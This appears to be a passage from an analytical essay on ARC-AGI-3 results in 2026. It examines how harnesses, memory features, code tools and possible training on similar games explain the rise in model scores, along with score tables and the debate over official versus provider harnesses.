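Fox and colleagues also added GPT-5.5's tools one at a time. The model scored 23.1% when it could only read the log, 27.2% with text search, 38.3% with Python and 41.2% once it could also write and edit files. Python raised the score most, and it helps with perception and planning as well as memory. A program can list the shapes on a board or search for the shortest route through a maze. On m0r0, in which the player steers two blocks at once, the PRO-LONG agent wrote such a search and found routes of more than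 50 actions. It scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% without the log.

PRO-LONG's prompt is about 30 lines long, but it gives the model more hints than the official one. It explains that a rising score means a cleared level, that most games have a budget of steps, and that fewer actions are better. It also suggests picking out connected shapes and asking whether each one is a player, a wall or a goal. Opus 4.7 and other models had mistaken a shrinking supply of moves for progress, and one line of this prompt would have warned them. The comparison agent got the same advice, so both agents' scores include its effect, but the difference of 15.7 to 21.0 points between them does not.

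### Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own notebook

*Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) reports a test of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led the launch report, with a different harness. The model scored 20.54% on the public set, at a cost of $774.

In Continual Harness, the model keeps written memories, a set of reusable Python routines, some specialised helpers and an editable version of its own instructions. A separate model call, the Refiner, rereads the raw record and corrects all four after each cleared level or lost game, and at regular intervals. Every memory has a confidence rating from 1, an untested guess, to 5, a rule that play has confirmed repeatedly. The ratings are meant to prevent the kind of mistake Opus 4.7 made in ka59, when it treated a theory that had worked once as a rule of the game.

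Karten ran the same Gemini model in Hermes, a second harness that also offers memory, saved skills and code. The model completed 70 levels there, compared with 64 in Continual Harness, but scored only 8.25%. On the levels it completed, it used an average of 15.3 times the human number of actions, compared with 1.48 times in Continual Harness. The Hermes runs lacked the official limit of five times the human count per level, which would have stopped the model before it finished many of those levels.

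Gemini used only about 13 of its 18,717 tool calls in Hermes (0.07%) to save a skill or a memory, and it kept rewriting the same kinds of program from scratch. At launch, it had also barely used the official harness's one channel for notes. This weakens the argument that Gemini only lacked somewhere to store its ideas. Continual Harness got better results from the model partly by making note-keeping routine instead of leaving it up to the model.

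The 20.54% score doesn't isolate the effect of memory either, because Gemini received a picture of the board as well as the text. Karten reports that OpenClaw, an agent that gives a model a persistent text scratchpad, scored only 5.2% with Opus 4.7.

### OpenAI's two settings

OpenAI's own experiment changed much less. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol no code, helpers or database. It rebuilt the official harness on its newer programming interface and turned on two settings that it also uses in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. Retained reasoning lets the model see its private reasoning from earlier turns. Compaction replaces the older part of the record with a summary when the record gets too long, and the game continues.

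Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. The reduction in text fits OpenAI's explanation that a model doesn't have to reconstruct its theory of the game before every key press if it remembers it. The amount of input hardly changed. OpenAI's limit was 175,000 tokens and the official harness's was 175,000 characters, but nearly all of the text is grid cells, and each cell takes one token.

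This is the best evidence that memory alone can hold a capable model back. However, OpenAI reports only one score for each condition and switched on both settings together, so it is unclear which of them mattered. The company was also defending its own model. Sol was not one of the launch models, and it already scored 13.3% without the settings, so it had useful ideas to remember. Keeping old theories helps a model little if it never forms the right one.

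### Taking the gap apart

In September 2026 the Foundation began reporting results from two official harnesses. The Standard harness is minimal and the same for every provider, and a model keeps only what it writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own versions of retained reasoning and compaction. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private set with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

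Lencevicius tried to find out which component is responsible by running Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games (ft09, sb26, r11l and cd82). The experiment goes from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter in three steps, each designed to change one thing. The scores are averages over the four games.

| Configuration | Oldest turns | Asks for notes | Returns earlier reasoning | Score |
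|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | dropped | yes | no | 9.2% |
| Summaries and notes | summarised | yes | no | 63.1% |
| Summaries only | summarised | no | no | 36.3% |
| Provider Adapter | summarised | no | yes | 71.8% |

Replacing truncation with summaries closed 86% of the 62.6-point gap. Removing the request for notes then reopened 43% of the original gap, and returning the model's earlier reasoning closed the remaining 57%.

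Retained reasoning contributed as much as 57% because the previous step had removed the notes. The Provider Adapter scored only 8.8 points higher than the configuration with summaries and notes, a difference of 14% of the gap. Notes and retained reasoning seem to serve much the same purpose, so a model with one benefits less from the other. Lencevicius did not test a configuration with both.

The design also leaves out the combination that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had at launch, which dropped old turns, did not ask for notes and did not keep earlier reasoning. That combination would presumably have scored below the Standard harness's 9.2%, but how far below is unknown.

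#### One run per cell

Lencevicius counted one run per game in each configuration and says the shares are not very firm. In ft09, two runs of the Standard harness scored 58% and 18%. With summaries only, an ft09 run reached 71% before it ended in an error. Lencevicius raised the limit on summary length to fix the cause and ran the game again. The new run, which is the one counted, scored 18%. Counting the earlier run instead would lower the share for retained reasoning from 57% to 35% and the loss from removing the notes from 43% to 21%.

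Lencevicius picked four games in which the published scores of the two harnesses were at least 20 points apart, so the results can't be used to estimate the gap in a typical game. Even among these four, the effect varied widely. The score on sb26 rose from 5% to 100% with any form of summary, while the score on r11l rose only from 6% to 14% with the full Provider Adapter.

#### What a model can look up again

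A separate experiment by Lencevicius explains why dropping earlier facts from the context is sometimes harmless. GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, had to use a fact that had appeared much earlier in a made-up task. When the harness had dropped the fact but the model could look it up, it answered correctly in all 200 cases. Without the lookup, it answered correctly in only 15 of 200 (7.5%), slightly below chance. Asking the model for notes raised this to 28.5%, recovering only a small part of the loss.

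In ARC-AGI-3, a model that forgets what a key does can usually press it again to find out, but the extra action lowers its score. What it learned on earlier levels is harder to recover, and later levels depend on that knowledge.

The published runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash on all 25 public games fit this. On the first two levels of a game, the model cleared 39 of the 47 levels it reached with the Standard harness and 47 of 50 with the Provider Adapter. From level 4 onwards, it cleared 15 of 26 with the Standard harness and 63 of 75 with the Provider Adapter. Lencevicius warns that these rates largely restate where each run stopped. Still, the model cleared most of the early levels even with the Standard harness, while the launch models lost nearly all their marks on those levels. Gemini 3.8 Flash was asked for notes, unlike the launch models, and it is also newer. Both differences probably contributed.

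### The dispute over harnesses

At launch, the Foundation argued against harnesses, saying that a future AGI will not need outside help designed for a particular task and that a score from a hand-built harness partly measures the intelligence of the people who built it. In *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, the user stephantul complained that Symbolica's score came from training problems and a custom harness.

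*ARC-AGI-3* names four abilities that the benchmark tests: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning with execution. When a harness assigns separate copies of the model to explore, theorise, test and solve, its designers have already made a decision that the benchmark leaves to the player. PRO-LONG's advice about step budgets likewise comes from someone who knows the games. These results show what Opus 4.6 could do with good direction, which official scores are meant to exclude.

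The same objection doesn't apply to letting a model keep its earlier reasoning, because doing so builds in no information about coloured grids or hidden win conditions. OpenAI argues that its models are trained to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and that customers use them that way, so a test that removes it measures an unusual version of the product. In its launch report, the Foundation predicted that the best general ideas from harness research would move into the models' own interfaces, as step-by-step reasoning had when OpenAI built it into o1.

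Chollet accepted much of this in July. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings that are "available to all API users". The Decoder took this as an admission that the official test had put Sol at a disadvantage.

The ARC Prize Foundation still reports the Standard score. It argues, reasonably, that a shared interface allows a like-for-like comparison between providers, and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. A person with a poor memory would soon start writing things down, and an AGI could do the same. But at launch the harness, though neutral between companies, favoured models that, like Opus 4.6, put their thoughts in their visible replies.

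A Python interpreter is harder to classify. It is a general tool, and millions of people use models that have one, but it does more than restore what the model already knew, and the human testers had nothing like it. In the Hacker News discussion, the user osti asked whether the chat versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, which call tools mid-answer, also count as models with harnesses. A test of the product people use would include the interpreter, but there is good reason to leave it out when comparing models with the human testers.

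### Public games and private ones

All the results above for Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro come from the public games. Both models came out before the Foundation released most of those games, so they are unlikely to have learned the solutions in training. But the people who built the harnesses could look at the games, which is why the Foundation refuses to count public scores.

The first milestone prize in the Foundation's competition, which uses the fully private games, went to a harness called The Duck. ARC Prize describes it as similar to the Duke harness, with a small open-source model that plays by writing and running Python. It drops its oldest messages, as the official harness did, but according to Lencevicius it also carries a structured note about the game's rules and goals from turn to turn. Such a design can evidently beat its rivals on games its developers have never seen, but the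 result doesn't show how the same model would have scored without the harness. Lencevicius also cites a competitor who added one layer at a time to a harness based on The Duck and found that almost none of the additions improved on the original, which supports the Foundation's low opinion of fine-tuned harnesses.

Running a launch model on the semi-private set with its reasoning retained would be the decisive experiment, but there is no sign that anyone has done this. Only ARC Prize can run it, because the games are secret. When ARC Prize introduced the Provider Adapter with GPT-6 Astra, it promised to report both conditions from then on but did not mention new runs of the March models.

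By a rough estimate, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score would have risen from 0.37% to 1.1% if retained reasoning and compaction had multiplied it by 2.9, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol. The nearly eightfold rise on Lencevicius's four games would have brought it to 2.9%. Neither multiplier necessarily applies to a model that rarely got past the early levels. Memory would have added almost nothing if Gemini mostly failed to find the right idea, but if it found the idea and lost it a turn later, memory could have let it reach the later levels, which account for most of the score, and raised its result far above 3%.

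## What later models scored

The best official score on the semi-private games stayed at about 0.5% until June 2026. It reached 30% in July, then 62.7% in September with the Standard harness, which lets a model keep only its visible notes. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses the provider's own memory features.

| Reported (2026) | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
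|---|---|---|---|
| March, revised in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| 1 May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| 1 May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | **81.2%** | 97.7% |
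| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | **100%** |

The scores up to July come from the only official harness at the time. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) gives Sol's score as 7.78% and the March record as 0.51%. The March figure supports the suspicion that the Foundation rounded its revised launch scores to one decimal place.

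ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that Opus 5 played only at High effort, not Max, because the testing window was short. The model still finished five public games that no earlier model had beaten. The Decoder reported that models had solved six public games by then, so all earlier models together had solved one.

ARC Prize lists one score for each autumn model in its running table, without naming the harness. The entries for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon match their Provider Adapter scores in ARC Prize's year-end results, and Fable 5.2's entry is far above its Standard score. Gemini 4 Carbon's 99.1% is therefore almost certainly a Provider Adapter score too.

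According to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), ARC Prize confirmed GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% score, the first by any model. With the Standard harness, however, Fable 5.2 scored 11 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra.

### The prize competition

On 4 December, ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 competition. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 part with 72.56%, and the $700,000 Grand Prize remains unclaimed.

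This score doesn't belong in the table above. Competitors play the 55 fully private games, and their programs must run offline within ARC Prize's computing limits, so they can't use Astra or Claude. But they may use software designed for these games.

Tufa Labs had also won the milestone prize in June, with a program called The Duck. According to ARC Prize, it ran on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model small enough to run locally, and could view the board as a picture, as text or in zoomed-in pieces. The team found that hand-crafted tools made the model play worse, and credited its gains to the pictures and to better base models.

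Unlike the games used in the official runs, the competition's fully private games never pass through an AI company's computers, so no company could have collected them for training. A small offline system scored 72.56% on them, while Opus 4.6 scored 42.4% on the easier public games with the best harness anyone had built for it.

### How Astra played

ARC Prize compared the number of actions GPT-6 Astra took on each level with the human baseline, which is the median among people who finished the level. At its highest effort setting and with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

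It also wrote unusually good notes. In the game s5i5, where the player lengthens, shortens and turns coloured mechanisms, one note begins "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1". This records the level, how far a hub has turned and how long a mechanism is. Another lists three steps in order: extend mechanism 8 to length 3, retract mechanism 10 to 2, then shorten 8 to 1. A third matches each control to the cell the player has to click.

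In cd82, Opus 4.7 identified that one key turned the container and another applied paint, but it never produced a plan like the one in the second note.

Such notes matter most in long games. At frame 708 of wa30, Astra wrote down the turn, its position, and that it was facing west and carrying nothing. If the Standard harness still had its July limit of about 42 frames, Astra's notes were its only record of the first 660 or so frames.

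In June, according to ARC Prize's notes, Opus 4.8 worked out by frame 5 of ar25 that two objects moved as mirror images about column 31. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 went further in July and wrote reflection equations, which the researchers had not seen a model do before. ARC Prize picked these examples, so they show that the models could do this but not how often they did.

ARC Prize also ran Astra with PRO-LONG, the Duke team's harness, which let it run code. In tu93, a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and one for moving patrols. A fourth program checked its predictions against what happened.

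Even Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic, was impressed. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he found it vindicating that an OpenAI product builds explicit symbolic models of a world, which he had urged for nearly a decade. But he thought the key question was how robust the ability is, and nobody outside OpenAI knows much about how the system works.

### What the Foundation had expected

Before the launch, the Foundation expected people to stay ahead of AI on action efficiency, because even a model that solved a game would probably need far more exploration than a person. In September, ARC Prize wrote that this remains true of brute-force programs but not of leading models, which show a "more binary-like pattern". Once they understand a game's mechanics, they generally play about as efficiently as people.

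The expectation was reasonable for that spring's models. Opus 4.7 needed 136 actions to clear the first level of ar25, and ARC Prize described its play as brute force. Opus 4.8 cleared the same level in 24 actions. If the 136-action run is the one that scored 0.15%, the human baseline was between 24 and 39 actions, so Opus 4.8 was at least as efficient as the typical person who cleared the level.

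ARC Prize has given two accounts of Opus 4.7 that don't quite agree. In May, it wrote that the model had read the mirrored movement correctly by step 4. In June, it wrote that the model never put the rule into words. The accounts may describe different runs, but their disagreement is a reason not to rely too heavily on any single reading of a trace.

Opus 4.8 also fits the binary pattern in dc22, where it played efficiently while it interpreted the game correctly, then failed completely. At frame 30 it identified that switches connected the parts of a maze, and it cleared three levels. On level 4 it spent about 490 actions on five theories that contradicted one another.

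If most models now either match the baseline on a level or get stuck, squaring the efficiency ratio affects scores much less than it did in March. Such a model would score nearly the same without the square, and its total is close to the weighted share of levels it completed.

In January, the Foundation's *ARC Prize 2025* made the broader argument that reasoning models are limited by knowledge coverage, meaning that they reason well only in areas their training data cover. A strict reading of this claim is hard to reconcile with a score of 99.9% on unpublished games whose mechanics overlap little with the public ones. On a looser reading, training may have covered the general activity of exploring an unknown game, even if it never included these games. Outsiders can't rule that out without access to Astra's training data, and a claim this flexible is difficult to refute.

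The Foundation's launch prediction that the best general ideas from harness research would move into the providers' own interfaces also held up well. Less than six months later, the Foundation was testing Astra with a harness that, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, uses documented features open to any developer.

The Foundation had also said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it maintained this position when OpenAI cited the 99.9% score in announcing the AGI era. Foundation co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize's reason is that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

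### Why the scores rose

#### Changes to the test

ARC Prize changed the scoring in April and the prompt in June, and added the second harness in September. The scoring change was too small to matter here. The new prompt included an invitation to take notes, which probably helped OpenAI's and Google's models, whose predecessors had written almost none.

Note-taking can't explain much of the rise in Anthropic's official scores, because Opus 4.6 was already taking notes in March. The scores rose from 0.50% to 30.2% in four months, then to 81.2% with the Standard harness in November.

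After OpenAI complained about the July test, The Decoder reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older type of interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had. If it did, Opus 5 may have played under better conditions than Sol, and the gap between their scores (30.2% and 7.8%) would overstate the difference between the models.

The strongest evidence that the test didn't simply become easy comes from the models that still do badly at it. ARC Prize's table includes several from October and November whose scores on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 are close to those of the March models, or not far below:

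| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (March) | 77.1% | 0.37% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Mercury 3 Preview | 61.8% | 0.17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| Muse Spark Open | 57.5% | 0.42% |

All five newer models played after the scoring and the prompt changed, and none reached 6%. Two scored about the same as the launch models. The other three scored higher, possibly in part because of these changes, but any such effect would be small compared with a rise to 62.7% or 81.2%.

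#### Notes and memory

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six effort settings, which control how much it reasons before each reply. The results show how much a model's score depends on what it can remember.

| Effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
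| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The Standard runs cost from about $26,000 (at max) to $50,000 (with reasoning off), and the Provider Adapter runs from about $17,000 to $23,000.

The reasoning setting hardly affects the score with the Provider Adapter, but with the Standard harness the score falls by 45 points from max to low, perhaps because a model that has to work out the game again on each turn needs a lot of reasoning.

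The score then doubles when reasoning is off altogether. ARC Prize doesn't comment on this, but a plausible explanation is that a model with no private reasoning may think in its visible replies instead, which the Standard harness keeps. At the low setting, Astra would think in private and lose that reasoning, as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did at launch.

In the bottom row, the Provider Adapter raised the score by 61.5 points. If the "none" setting really removes private reasoning, the adapter had little or none to retain, so compaction would account for most of the gain. Lencevicius's experiment with Gemini 3.8 Flash suggested the same.

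Other developers got similar results by adding tools as well as memory. NVIDIA (2026) reports 100% for Opus 5 inside its agent system AVO, compared with the official 30%. Zeng and colleagues report 98.98% for a harness called Schema, in which the model writes each game's rules as a program and tests it against the real game. They ran Opus 4.8 first, then used the stronger Claude Fable 5 to rerun every game that scored below 80, and kept the better result, which can only raise the score.

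These scores are on the public games, where Opus 4.8's official score was only 4.9%. By early summer, models probably already had some of the ability behind the autumn scores but couldn't use it because of their harness.

Scores also rose when the harness stayed nearly the same, so memory can't be the whole explanation. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness based on PRO-LONG. On the public games, Opus 5 scored 99.95% with this harness, while Opus 4.6 scored 42.4% with PRO-LONG itself. The harnesses aren't identical, but both gave the model a full record of the game, so most of the difference in scores must come from the models.

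#### Training on similar games

Opus 5 came out four months after the public games did, so its 99.95% may reflect training on those games or on recordings of people solving them. Developers could also have generated thousands of similar games for practice. They know that this approach works on the older puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that the team that won the 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2 relied heavily on synthetic data.

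No company has said that it did this for ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets" on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, which is too vague to show whether OpenAI did. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, and those tasks could easily include games.

The ratio of public to semi-private scores fell between June and July, from 3.3 for Opus 4.8 to 1.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If developers had trained narrowly on the public games, the ratio should have risen. This is weak evidence, because it comes from only two models, made by different companies, and ratios tend to shrink as scores rise. But by September Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private set, which memorised solutions to public games can't explain.

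Developers could still train a model on a wide variety of invented games. This would teach it how such games usually work, as a session of nine games did for the human testers. Whether that counts as overfitting or as learning a general skill depends partly on how the terms are defined. The private games are supposed to differ enough that only the general skill transfers.

#### Better general ability

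The Decoder reports that ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, and ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra also improved on other benchmarks, scoring 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld 2.0, where Sol had scored 65.7%.

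Independent tests showed much smaller gains than the rise from 7.8% to 62.7%. TNW reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its Intelligence Index, the same score as Astra's predecessor. Astra gained about 80 Elo points on long knowledge-work tasks, which corresponds to winning roughly 61% of head-to-head comparisons, but lost about as much on a benchmark that weights tasks by their economic value.

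The same thing happened on a smaller scale in November, when GPT-6.2 Astra gained 7.6 points on the Standard harness while, according to TecStudio, its score on Artificial Analysis's coding index didn't change.

General ability still matters, since the models that lead on ARC-AGI-3 are the companies' flagships and the small models are far behind. But it rose too slowly between Sol and Astra to explain the jump by itself. A better explanation is that Astra became much more capable of keeping a coherent theory of an unfamiliar system over hundreds of steps. A small improvement in this skill may also raise scores sharply, because each level of a game builds on the last and the last levels carry most of the marks. A model that makes slightly fewer mistakes can go from getting stuck on level 2 to finishing the game.

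### Comparing with March on equal terms

In September, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW, which had made the same comparison, later pointed out that the scores came from different harnesses and that 62.7% was the right number to compare.

Even Astra's 62.7% is not directly comparable with the March scores. GPT-5.4 played at High effort, where Astra scored 54.8%, and was not invited to take notes. Astra's runs also cost far more, and all twelve exceeded the $10,000 limit that applied at launch. If ARC Prize had stopped the 62.7% run at that limit and marked the remaining games as wrong, Astra would have scored about 24%, assuming that each game cost about the same.

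That is still 48 times Opus 4.6's revised score. The budget doesn't explain the launch models' lower scores, because all four finished their runs for less than $9,000.
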